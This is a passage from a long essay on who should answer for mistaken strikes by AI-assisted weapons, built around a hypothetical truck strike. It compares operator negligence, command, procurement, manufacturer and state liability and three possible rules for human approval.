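If approvers can go to prison when they see ten minutes of video but not when they see ten seconds, a commander who wants to protect the unit from prosecution has a reason to show them only ten seconds, and the approvers might welcome that.

Clearing the approver creates a problem for the commander, though, because an inquiry has to find that the approver lacked real control over the strike. A commander who had assured the public that a human made the final decision would then have to explain why that human couldn't have made it properly. But that prospect deters nobody if the finding stays secret, or if nobody has to answer for how the approver's role was designed.

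The rule might also encourage operators not to look. If "had the information" means only what the approver noticed, an approver who zooms in, sees something odd and approves anyway risks liability, while one who never zooms in does not. A recklessness standard has the same flaw because it covers only people who were aware of the risk. Liability should therefore depend on what the approver *could* have seen in the time available. An approver who skipped the training or ignored the zoom button couldn't use their ignorance as an excuse.

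In criminal cases, that would mean punishing negligence. Coco suggests that lawmakers consider this, or even *strict liability*, which requires no guilty state of mind, perhaps with lighter sentences than for deliberate crimes. Of the two, only negligence fits the rule, because strict liability could convict an approver who never had a chance of noticing the pipes. Coco hopes that liability would make operators more careful. Early experiments seemed to show that having to answer for decisions has this effect, though he adds that the finding is disputed.

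He also suggests making operators explain why they approved a target. Typing "long tubes on a raised launcher" would take several of the thirty seconds, but it would show better than a click whether the approver had looked.

### The moral gambit

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard take almost the opposite approach. In 2022 they proposed that the people who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon should knowingly accept moral responsibility for what it does, including things nobody could have predicted. They call this a "moral gambit". It resembles Champagne and Tonkens's "blank check" but requires much more preparation. The people who accept this responsibility must understand the weapon, and the army must assess how predictable it is, audit its use and set up ways to remedy mistakes.

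Taddeo and Blanchard would allow the gambit only for weapons that aren't used to kill, because otherwise it would be a gamble with other people's lives. So it couldn't justify a missile strike on a truck. It is also better suited to a senior officer who has weeks to study a weapon and can decline to use it than to an approver posted to a desk.

Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, doubts that armies would hold anyone to the gambit. He cites the lack of punishment after the Kabul strike and an Amnesty International report, which found that American commanders decide whether a case goes to trial, even when it might call their own judgment into question. An officer who took the gambit and lost could therefore go unpunished.

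Chomanski worries that officers would become too cautious if armies did enforce responsibility. He compares them to American drug regulators, who get blamed when a drug they approved kills people but rarely when people die waiting for one. In the early 1980s a team reviewing a new kind of insulin was ready to recommend approval after four months, although the average review took more than two and a half years. The team leader's supervisor agreed the evidence was compelling but refused to sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. The team leader got it approved while the supervisor was on holiday.

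An approver faces a similar imbalance. If they approve the strike and it kills a plumber, investigators can find their name in the log. If they refuse and the truck later fires rockets at a town, fewer people will connect the deaths with the refusal. The demonstrable control rule doesn't punish a competent judgment that turns out to be wrong, so it should reduce the fear of being blamed for approving a strike, but only if approvers trust the court to apply it properly.

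The rule's more serious problem is leniency, because it would make punishment harder in an army that already punishes very few people for mistaken strikes. Still, it might not have protected anyone in the Kabul case, where personnel had watched the car for hours and could hardly have claimed that they lacked time.

The rule limits only punishment, so an approver it protects should still have to tell an inquiry what was on the screen and how long they had to decide. They may be more candid about how little they saw if they know the army can't punish them for missing something they had no real chance to notice.

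## If the operator is excused, who else can be made to answer?

Suppose the army clears the person who approved the strike on the truck, because most trained approvers make the same mistake in a replay. The plumber's family could still seek to hold accountable the commander who ran the targeting desk, the officials who let the software into service, the company that made it, or the state. Each of them had more time to think than the approver did, but the law makes it hard to hold most of them responsible.

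### Commanders

Justice in Conflict traces the modern form of command responsibility to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. An American military commission convicted him over his troops' atrocities without direct evidence linking him to them. According to Crootof, tribunals no longer hold commanders strictly liable for their subordinates' crimes, and tend to look for something like gross negligence.

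Command responsibility still requires a subordinate's crime, which a machine can't commit. Adding a human approver doesn't necessarily make the commander liable. If Heller is right about honest mistakes, an approver who makes one commits no war crime, so there is no crime the commander failed to prevent.

It may work better to charge the commander for their own actions. Crootof thinks that anyone who recklessly deployed an autonomous weapon in a city, when it couldn't tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, could already be prosecuted for a war crime. For the truck, the charge might be that the commander read a report saying the software mistook pipes for rockets one time in five, and still gave approvers thirty seconds per target on a road full of civilian traffic. This charge doesn't depend on anyone else's guilt, and the commander can't plead lack of time.

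The obstacle is again the commander's state of mind. The International Criminal Court usually does not convict for recklessness, and a commander who never opened the report may not even have been reckless. A negligence standard would cover that commander, and it has some precedent. In 1921 a German court convicted a captain of causing death through culpable negligence after he passed on what he wrongly believed was an order to kill wounded enemies. The Netherlands and Azerbaijan allow prosecutions for war crimes committed negligently.

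Crootof opposes making this the general rule. She argues that deaths from carelessness are so common in war that every commander would be a war criminal, and prosecutors would either choose cases for political reasons or bring none. That is a good reason not to treat ordinary carelessness as a war crime, but a weaker reason to spare a grossly careless commander from prosecution under national military law. American military law already punishes culpable negligence that kills.

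A commander can also be relieved of command without having committed a crime. Filler gives the example of a navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew's negligence causes a collision. The navy relieves her of command because she was responsible for building a crew that could sail safely without her. An army could treat the head of a targeting desk the same way. It would need to check that this person could have changed the time limit or the software, because otherwise it would only be choosing a more senior scapegoat.

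### The people who let the weapon into service

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. (The campaign group took its name from this article.) In *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, Reed cites research which found that states have implemented this duty poorly and that most states have no review mechanism.

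Even a diligent review might not have helped the plumber. The duty to review weapons falls on the state, so a reviewer doesn't commit a crime merely by approving a bad one. Some former Pentagon officials also argue that software that only labels targets isn't a weapon. If so, lawyers may review the missile but never the software.

The legal scholar Geoffrey Corn has proposed "procurement responsibility", under which the officials who acquire a weapon would answer for foreseeable failures in its review and testing. Crootof objects that this is criminal negligence under another name. Procurement responsibility would be easier to defend as a reason to dismiss officials than to imprison them.

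Mary Cummings, who ran the missile software experiments described earlier, is a former navy fighter pilot. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argues that states should demand "meaningful human certification" of autonomous weapons rather than meaningful human control. She thinks people under time pressure, with too much information and lives at stake, are very far from in control, whether or not they hold the trigger.

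Cummings's certification has two layers. At the strategic layer, a senior person certifies that a target is legitimate under stated conditions. At the design layer, the makers and the military must prove that the weapon can identify and attack that kind of target better than people would in similar circumstances. Cummings thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile passes for fixed, well-mapped targets such as bridges. In 2019 she thought weapons relying on machine learning to find moving targets failed badly. If they ever passed, she says, we would be obliged to use them.

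People also make mistakes at the strategic layer. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because planners using faulty maps had mistaken it for a warehouse about 500 yards away. The bomb hit the location they had chosen. Cummings says the line of accountability is quite clear in such a case, because someone approved the target in advance after a review.

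For the truck, the design layer matters more. A certifier would have had to test whether the software and a person with thirty seconds to decide could together tell pipes from rockets. Cummings concedes that engineers don't know how to test learning software for every error it might make, which weakens her standard here. A certifier could end up signing off on a weapon that nobody can properly assess, much as the approver signed off on a label. But unlike the approver, a certifier can postpone the decision for six months and ask for more tests.

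### The maker

When a weapon is defective, the army that bought it may have legal recourse that victims lack. The philosopher Peter Asaro told the Future of Life Institute that the American military could sue a supplier for a bad product, but that "You don't really have liability in war". The military may not want to sue, since a trial would publicise its own mistakes.

When Human Rights Watch reviewed American law in 2015, victims faced two kinds of immunity. One protects manufacturers when the government chose the design. It comes from *Boyle*, a 1988 case about a Marine pilot who drowned after his helicopter crashed. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is immune if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer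 warned the government of the dangers.

The other immunity covered claims arising from combat, and courts applied it broadly. *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co* (Central District of California, 1993) concerned a missile that hit friendly forces in the Gulf War. The plaintiffs suspected a manufacturing defect but had no evidence, so they asked the court to let them look for some. The judge ruled that makers of sophisticated weapons were also protected against claims of manufacturing defects.

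The Supreme Court has since narrowed the combat immunity in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016 a Taliban operative working for a contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan blew himself up, killing five people. He had built the bomb on the base with tools he didn't need for his job. The army blamed the contractor, Fluor, mainly for failing to supervise him. Winston Hencely, a soldier who suffered brain injuries when he confronted the bomber, sued Fluor. Lower courts threw the case out because it arose from combat, but in April the Supreme Court revived it by six votes to three. It held that contractors aren't immune for conduct the military neither ordered nor authorised.

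The court's reasoning could apply to weapons, although the case wasn't about one. The court repeated an example from *Boyle* in which the government buys an air conditioner, specifying how much it must cool but not how to build it. The maker can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature. If an army orders software that recognises rocket launchers 95 percent of the time but doesn't specify how to train it, the maker's position seems similar to the air conditioner company's. It seems closer to the helicopter company's if the army chose the training images itself.

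The plumber's family would still have to prove that the software was defective. Human Rights Watch notes that American courts have been reluctant to find manufacturing defects in software, and that proving a design defect usually means hiring experts to describe a safer design. The government could also withhold the evidence as a state secret.

But even a failed lawsuit might produce useful evidence. A company that relies on *Boyle* has to show that it warned the government, and the warning would probably identify an official who knew about the pipes and bought the software anyway. Justice Alito, dissenting in *Hencely*, worried that Fluor would try to blame the military, demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders. That would be a real burden in wartime, but it is also much of what a family would hope to get from a trial.

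The ruling has made contractors reconsider risk and pricing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026). Cummings would go further and stop the government from indemnifying weapon makers against battlefield accidents. A company has less reason to test its software on pipes if taxpayers cover the damages.

### The state

A state must make full reparation for internationally wrongful acts attributable to it, even if nobody identifies a guilty soldier. Reparation can mean paying compensation, acknowledging the breach or apologising. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) says the UN's work on these weapons clearly reaffirms that states remain responsible for deploying AI in war.

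The main obstacle is finding a court. After the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, victims' families sued the United States for negligence and the makers of the ship's combat system for design defects, as Judge Reinhardt recounts in his opinion on the case. According to Human Rights Watch, the combat exceptions blocked both claims. Iran went to the International Court of Justice, which can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States contested the court's jurisdiction, then agreed in 1996 to pay the families $61.8 million. It never admitted fault, and the navy never publicly punished anyone.

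Crootof thinks the United States objected more to moral blame than to paying. It offered compensation soon after the disaster but rejected accusations of a "massacre". She therefore proposes a category of "war torts", for which a state would pay without having to be called a criminal. A tort is a civil wrong, such as careless driving that injures someone. A war tort could also be a war crime, just as one assault can lead to both a prosecution and a lawsuit.

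In her 2016 version, states would be strictly liable for serious violations by their autonomous weapons. Victims wouldn't have to show that anyone had been careless, which they could rarely do without the state's own records. Strict liability would also give states a reason to use the weapons less. Under a negligence rule, a state that took reasonable care would pay nothing, however often it used them.

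That version would do little for the plumber's family, since a person approved the strike. A state could escape strict liability by having someone click to approve each strike. In 2022, Crootof broadened the proposal to cover both lawful and unlawful acts of war that harm civilians. The family would then have a claim whether software or a person chose the target, even if the mistake was reasonable.

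She suggests a special tribunal, with independent officials who could sue on behalf of victims too poor or too far away to do it themselves. Powerful states would have to consent, and they might prefer the voluntary payments they already make, which let them decide whom to pay and how much.

The money probably wouldn't deter governments much. Crootof cites a report that the United States paid about $32 million between 2001 and early 2007 to civilians harmed in Afghanistan and Iraq and to families of the dead. That would buy about 32 Tomahawk missiles at Cummings's price of roughly $1 million each. A public judgment might embarrass a government more than the payment would.

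War torts also can't condemn a person, so Human Rights Watch's objection to no-fault payments applies to them. Strict liability could make an explanation less likely, because a state that owes money regardless of fault doesn't need to find out what went wrong. It could pay the plumber's family, close the file and keep the thirty-second limit. To prevent this, a tribunal would have to require the state to explain the strike as well as pay.

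### Rules for institutions

Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who doubted that prosecutors would charge a commander over a drone nobody could observe, wants rules that go beyond individual intent. In November 2026 he called for enforceable duties on states that field unpredictable weapons, and for liability for the companies that build them. He complained that the government experts' text gives those companies no responsibility. His article doesn't say what standard a company would have to meet, and the Geneva conference that followed agreed on neither proposal.

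Reed argues for "imputed accountability", which means holding a person or organisation responsible for a violation they didn't directly commit. Employers already face something similar when a worker is hurt because managers neglected safety rules. Reed thinks this approach is needed because individual responsibility is too limited, weapons reviews are unreliable and diplomacy has stalled, but she thinks it is unlikely to be adopted.

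Holding someone responsible for a violation they didn't commit can come close to scapegoating. It is fair in the employer's case because the managers had a duty and the power to fulfil it. Under the same test, an inquiry could hold a procurement office to account for buying untested software, but not a junior officer whose name happened to be on the form.

Filler argues that any gap in accountability results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not from technology. Minab partly supports him, since officials chose to cut the team that might have noticed the school. But institutions didn't choose every part of the problem. Criminal courts require a guilty mind for good reasons, and some deaths will happen even when everyone took care, though institutions can still choose whether anyone has to explain those deaths.

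One way to get explanations is to take inquiries away from the army that made the strike. Responsible Statecraft published a proposal for independent investigations with binding access to evidence, modelled on those for air crashes.

### When many people share responsibility

Each person can more easily blame another when an inquiry has more people to question. Abou-Elias and Mauldin note that an error may come from the sensor, the code, the algorithm, a human's orders or behaviour that nobody designed. Filler accepts that people who each handle one small step may see themselves as technicians rather than as responsible for a killing. Senior leaders can then say they knew too little, which pushes blame down the ranks.

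The objection is partly right about how people behave, but it wrongly assumes that blaming more people leaves less blame for each. In 1994 two American fighter pilots misidentified two American helicopters over northern Iraq and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but another controller on the same plane, who was talking to the fighters, didn't know. One investigation counted 130 human errors, but the blame can't sensibly be divided by 130. The pilots can be fully answerable for the misidentification, and the controllers for not talking to each other.

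Filler similarly says that distributing responsibility "clarifies rather than dilutes" it, provided that each person answers for what they had authority over. In the truck case, the company would have to explain what it tested and what it told the army. The official who accepted the software would have to explain why those tests were enough, and the commander would have to explain why approvers got thirty seconds. Crootof adds that courts routinely sort out such competing claims.

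This works less well when each decision relied on another. Suppose the official accepted software that was wrong one time in twenty because a person would check every target, and the commander allowed thirty seconds for each check because the software had passed its review. Each can reasonably defend their own decision, but nobody answers for the combination. An army could close that gap by extending Cummings's certification to the whole arrangement and requiring one named official to test the software, the screen, the time limit and the approver together before the first strike.

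## Is mandatory human approval worth the risk of scapegoating?

An official who tested the truck's software, screen, time limit and approver together might find that the approver catches very few mistakes. The army could then improve the approver's setup, remove the approver, or change nothing and accept that some approvers will take blame they don't deserve. Whether the last option is ever defensible depends on what the approver is there to do.

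### What is the human for?

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that lawmakers often respond to worries about an algorithm by adding a person without saying what that person should achieve. They list nine roles a human might play, including preserving jobs. Four of these roles matter most for lethal force.

The most obvious reason to require human approval is that it can catch errors. Michigan once used software called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud. A later audit found that 93 percent of its accusations were wrong when no human had reviewed them, compared with 44 percent when one had. The two groups of cases may have differed, so human review might not explain the whole gap. But the audit suggests that review can remove many errors and still leave far too many.

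Human approval slows the pace of attacks even if the approver has no skill at judging targets. An approver who spends thirty seconds on each target can approve at most 960 in an eight-hour shift, and one who spends ten minutes can approve at most 48. An army can get around this limit by adding approvers or cutting the time spent on each target.

*Showing respect* for those targeted is harder to pin down. Some people think a decision is more humane simply because a human made it. Crootof and colleagues find it more plausible that a human shows respect by doing something useful, such as considering a person's circumstances or letting them contest the decision. The driver of a targeted truck can't contest the strike, so in war this mostly means considering circumstances.

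Accountability can mean giving an inquiry someone to punish, which is fair if the person had the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. But an approver who lacked all of these can still be a useful witness. They can say whether the picture froze, what the commander said to the last person who refused a target, and whether everyone on the shift had stopped zooming in, most of which a log would miss.

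So an approver who catches no errors at all may still limit the number of strikes and help an inquiry.

### The case for keeping the approver

Being killed by mistake is much worse than being blamed unfairly. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and reviewers catch 30 of those errors. If the army unfairly punishes the approver for one in twenty of the remaining 70 mistaken strikes, three or four approvers suffer an injustice, but review prevents 30 mistaken strikes. People who live near the targets would accept that trade. Many soldiers might too, since armies already ask them to risk their lives to protect civilians.

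A strict rule is also easy to check. Inspectors may argue for years about whether a commander exercised "appropriate" judgment, but they can more easily establish whether somebody approved an attack. If armies can decide case by case whether they need an approver, they will tend to decide they don't when they are in a hurry, which is when mistakes are likely.

However, this argument doesn't excuse the injustice. A soldier who dies protecting civilians is usually killed by an enemy the army couldn't control, but the army decides whom it punishes, so it could keep the approver and stop scapegoating them.

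### The freedom not to shoot

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) give a reason to keep human approval even if machines follow the law better than soldiers do. The laws of war permit soldiers to attack enemy fighters but never oblige them to, so a soldier can choose to spare one. George Orwell did this in the Spanish Civil War. He saw an enemy running half-dressed along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands, and chose not to shoot because he felt he was looking at a fellow creature.

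An autonomous weapon would fire at a lawful target that a soldier might choose to spare. Shany and Shereshevsky worry that such weapons could attack every lawful target, all the time, making war deadlier without breaking any rule. They also think it matters to human dignity that the outcome isn't fixed in advance, so a soldier should be able to refuse for any reason, even a whim, and the person targeted should be able to hope for that.

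They concede that this concern might be outweighed if machines greatly reduced suffering, and that the argument would weaken if engineers built weapons that sometimes held back. One could add that a weapon that randomly spared one target in twenty would give people as much hope as a soldier who might spare them on a whim. If that seems like a poor substitute, then the person's choice matters rather than the uncertainty of the outcome.

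Heller argues that any case for human targeting based on soldiers' compassion must also count the civilians soldiers kill out of cruelty. This is a good objection to having soldiers do all the targeting, but a weaker one to requiring human approval, because an approver who can only accept or refuse the software's proposals can spare someone out of pity but can't add a target out of hatred.

However, Shany and Shereshevsky's argument doesn't require human approval. They want a person to be able to step in at some point during the attack, and a supervisor on the loop can do that. They also think a formal power to refuse is enough, because we treat soldiers as making choices even when they act under heavy pressure. So they don't extend their objection to decision-support systems, even if users mostly defer to what the systems recommend.

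Requiring only a formal choice sets the bar too low. Orwell could see the man holding up his trousers, but the person who approved the strike on the truck saw a box around a vehicle, and nothing about the driver that could have moved them to spare him. A scapegoat also has a formal choice, because an inquiry can always point out that nobody forced them to click. Shany and Shereshevsky leave responsibility for violations outside their argument, so they don't claim that a choice sufficient to respect dignity is also sufficient to justify blame.

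### Ramos and Petrov

In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading Army Rangers through the mountains of Khowst, in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls that he immediately told his commander the decision and the responsibility were his.

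This story is an odd defence of human judgment, since the human got it wrong despite having air support, good radios and an elite unit. Ramos accepts that software might have helped by flagging contradictions between the reports. He argues that AI should inform the decision but not make it, at least in close combat on the ground, where a figure in a window might be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

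Ramos also says that AI "structurally cannot" replace people in close combat. One firefight can't establish that, and a rule that depends on it could become outdated. CNAS's *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018) warned that the speed of technical change is a major problem for any ban based on what machines can do today.

His story is better evidence about accountability. He could have held fire, he knew where each report came from, and he can still explain why he believed them. The person who approved the strike on the truck, if equally honest, might only be able to say that the label read "rockets".

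People who defend human judgment often mention Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose story opens Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*. On 26 September 1983, a satellite system reported five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union, which was on alert after shooting down an airliner three weeks earlier and killing 269 people. Petrov correctly decided that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles.

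Petrov's decision is an example of a person using knowledge that a warning system lacked, but it isn't evidence of how often people do this. We remember Petrov because he was right, whereas the crew of the *Vincennes* reportedly overruled their ship's system and were wrong. Petrov's job was also to pass warnings to superiors, not to approve an attack, and those superiors might have doubted the alarm themselves.

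### The case against

Deptula argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that well-designed autonomous weapons could make the use of force more ethical, and that trying to ban them is counterproductive. If he is right about the weapons, people could die because an approver rejected a correct target.

The reviewers who catch 30 wrong targets also reject 45 of the 900 correct ones. If those 45 escape, the review saves lives only when a mistaken strike kills more than one and a half times as many people as an escaped target later kills. If better software cuts the share of wrong targets to 1 percent, the same reviewers will prevent 3 mistaken strikes and reject about 50 correct targets, so a mistaken strike would have to be more than 16 times as deadly as an escaped target. The case for approval is stronger when the approver can ask for another look,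 because a wrong refusal may then delay the strike by only a few minutes.

Sometimes there isn't time for a person to judge each target. Suppose 50 drones appear 5 kilometres from a base, flying at 50 metres a second. They will arrive in 100 seconds, and an approver who takes ten seconds over each will have judged only ten. It seems sensible to let the approver consent once to shooting down the whole swarm, but a strict rule would require a separate judgement for each drone.

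Green's worry about weak oversight applies here too. If human approval makes fast killing look supervised, more people may die even when the reviewer catches some errors.

The remaining objection is that an army uses the approver if it keeps them at a desk mainly to reassure the public. Crootof and colleagues call this a "stand-in" role, in which the human is there to show that somebody has done something about the risks. They suspect that many humans in the loop have this role.

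They also describe what can happen to such people. In 2017 the American destroyer *John McCain* collided with another vessel, killing ten sailors. The destroyer's captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode without knowing that this removed several safeguards. The navy charged him with homicide, and he had far more standing to defend himself than a junior approver would. Nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system faced any known consequences, and the navy committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version on its destroyers.

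An approver can suffer even if nobody else blames them. *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article on teams of soldiers and machines, suggests that being enmeshed with machines could contribute to moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something one believes was wrong. The approver may know that they clicked and two people died, but be unsure whether they really made the decision.

### What the trade depends on

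The number of errors that approvers catch matters most, partly because it affects how unfair the blame is. Suppose again that the army punishes the approver in one in twenty mistaken strikes. If approvers catch none of 100 errors, the army punishes five people and civilians gain nothing. If approvers catch 80, the army punishes one person, and 80 mistaken strikes don't happen.

The five are also more likely to be scapegoats. Approvers usually catch few errors because they lack time, information, training or authority, and it is unfair to blame them when they lack these things. So there isn't really a trade-off between protecting civilians and avoiding scapegoating, because an approval step that protects civilians well will tend to produce few scapegoats.

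Even an approver who rarely catches errors can slow the pace of attacks, leave room for mercy and serve as a witness. Someone who values these benefits highly could defend mandatory approval on those grounds. But an army can keep them without punishing approvers for errors they couldn't have caught.

Whether a weak approval step is worth keeping also depends on what would replace it. Defending a thirty-second review does harm if the army would otherwise give approvers ten minutes and live video. But if the army would otherwise let the software fire by itself, an approver who catches 30 percent of errors is worth having, as long as their presence doesn't increase the number of strikes.

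Which of these is realistic depends on the setting. In a targeting centre far from the front, better control mostly requires staff, screens and patience. When jamming cuts a drone's link, the only options are to let the drone choose a target or to call off the attack. A strict rule would require calling it off, but an army that is losing ground may not obey.

A treaty is unlikely to settle the matter soon, so for now governments will mostly choose their own rules.

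### Three possible rules

A *strict rule* would require a person to approve every engagement. It is the easiest to check, but it would make some missile defences useless, and a person could satisfy it by clicking a button after thirty seconds.

A *rule for attacks on people* would let weapons strike missiles or tanks by themselves but leave attacks on people to a human. The ICRC proposes a similar ban. Its August 2026 wording covers autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. One reason for the ban is that a fighter may surrender or be wounded after the weapon is launched. The ICRC also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire such weapons.

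The precedent is landmines. States first restricted them and later banned those designed to kill people, as the ICRC recounts in its position paper. The ICRC would also ban weapons whose effects users can't adequately predict, as Al-Monitor (2026) reports. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on 3 December, renewed the call for a ban on weapons that target people.

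A rule about targeting people wouldn't have covered the Zaporizhzhia strike. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) calls it the first reported use of such weapons against civilians, but the drones were looking for fuel containers, and the people they killed were running for shelter nearby. The rule also might not cover a drone that looks for pickup trucks. The ICRC's companion proposal would cover both cases, because it restricts autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature.

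A *rule based on demonstrable control* would require tests to show that somebody can really judge the attack. That person might be an approver, a supervisor or the commander who launches the weapon. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, similarly urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgment throughout the engagement rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating a weapon.

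When nobody can show control over an attack, the default has to be that it doesn't go ahead. If the army were allowed to attack without an approver in such cases, it would have a reason to build bad screens.

| | Strict rule | Rule for attacks on people | Rule based on demonstrable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile approaching a ship | An officer must consent, perhaps too late | The gun may fire by itself | The gun may fire by itself if tests show that the captain's settings keep friendly jets safe |
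| The plumber's truck | The strike is allowed, because someone clicked | The strike is allowed, because someone clicked | No strike until tests show that approvers can tell pipes from rockets |
| Jammed drone heading for a gas station | No strike | Allowed, unless the rule also limits which objects the drone may target | No strike unless the commander could judge before launch who would be there |

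The first two rules give the same answer for the truck. They specify when a human must approve, but not what counts as approval.

### Which premises lead to which rule?

Someone who thinks that every exception will grow and that even a distracted human is better than none should favour the strict rule. They then have to either accept that some ships and bases will be harder to defend, or allow an exception for incoming missiles and hope it stays small.

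Requiring human approval for attacks on people suits those who think it is wrong in itself for a machine to select a human being to kill. It also suits people who have no view on that but think machines recognise warships much better than they recognise surrender. If machines improved, this practical reason for the rule might no longer apply, but the moral one still would.

For those who care most about preventing mistaken deaths and blaming people fairly, the demonstrable control rule is in theory the best of the three, but it works only if someone outside the unit sees the tests. If an army can certify its own approvers in secret, the rule will permit whatever the army was already doing, and a cruder rule that outsiders can check would be better.

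Someone who expects machines to make far fewer mistakes than people, and who sees no separate value in a person's ability to refuse, has little reason to want any of these rules. They should instead want commanders and certifiers to be accountable for the weapons. Shany and Shereshevsky would ask them to show that the machines are much better. That is a fair demand, because nobody has published such evidence for moving targets among civilians.

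A government could also combine the rules. It could require human approval for any attack likely to kill people, exempt defences against missiles and drones with nobody on board, and count an approval only if tests show that approvers can catch the software's known mistakes. Even if the tests stayed secret or proved worthless, a person would still have to approve the strike. That would be a weak safeguard for the plumber, and the approver would need protection from blame for its weakness.
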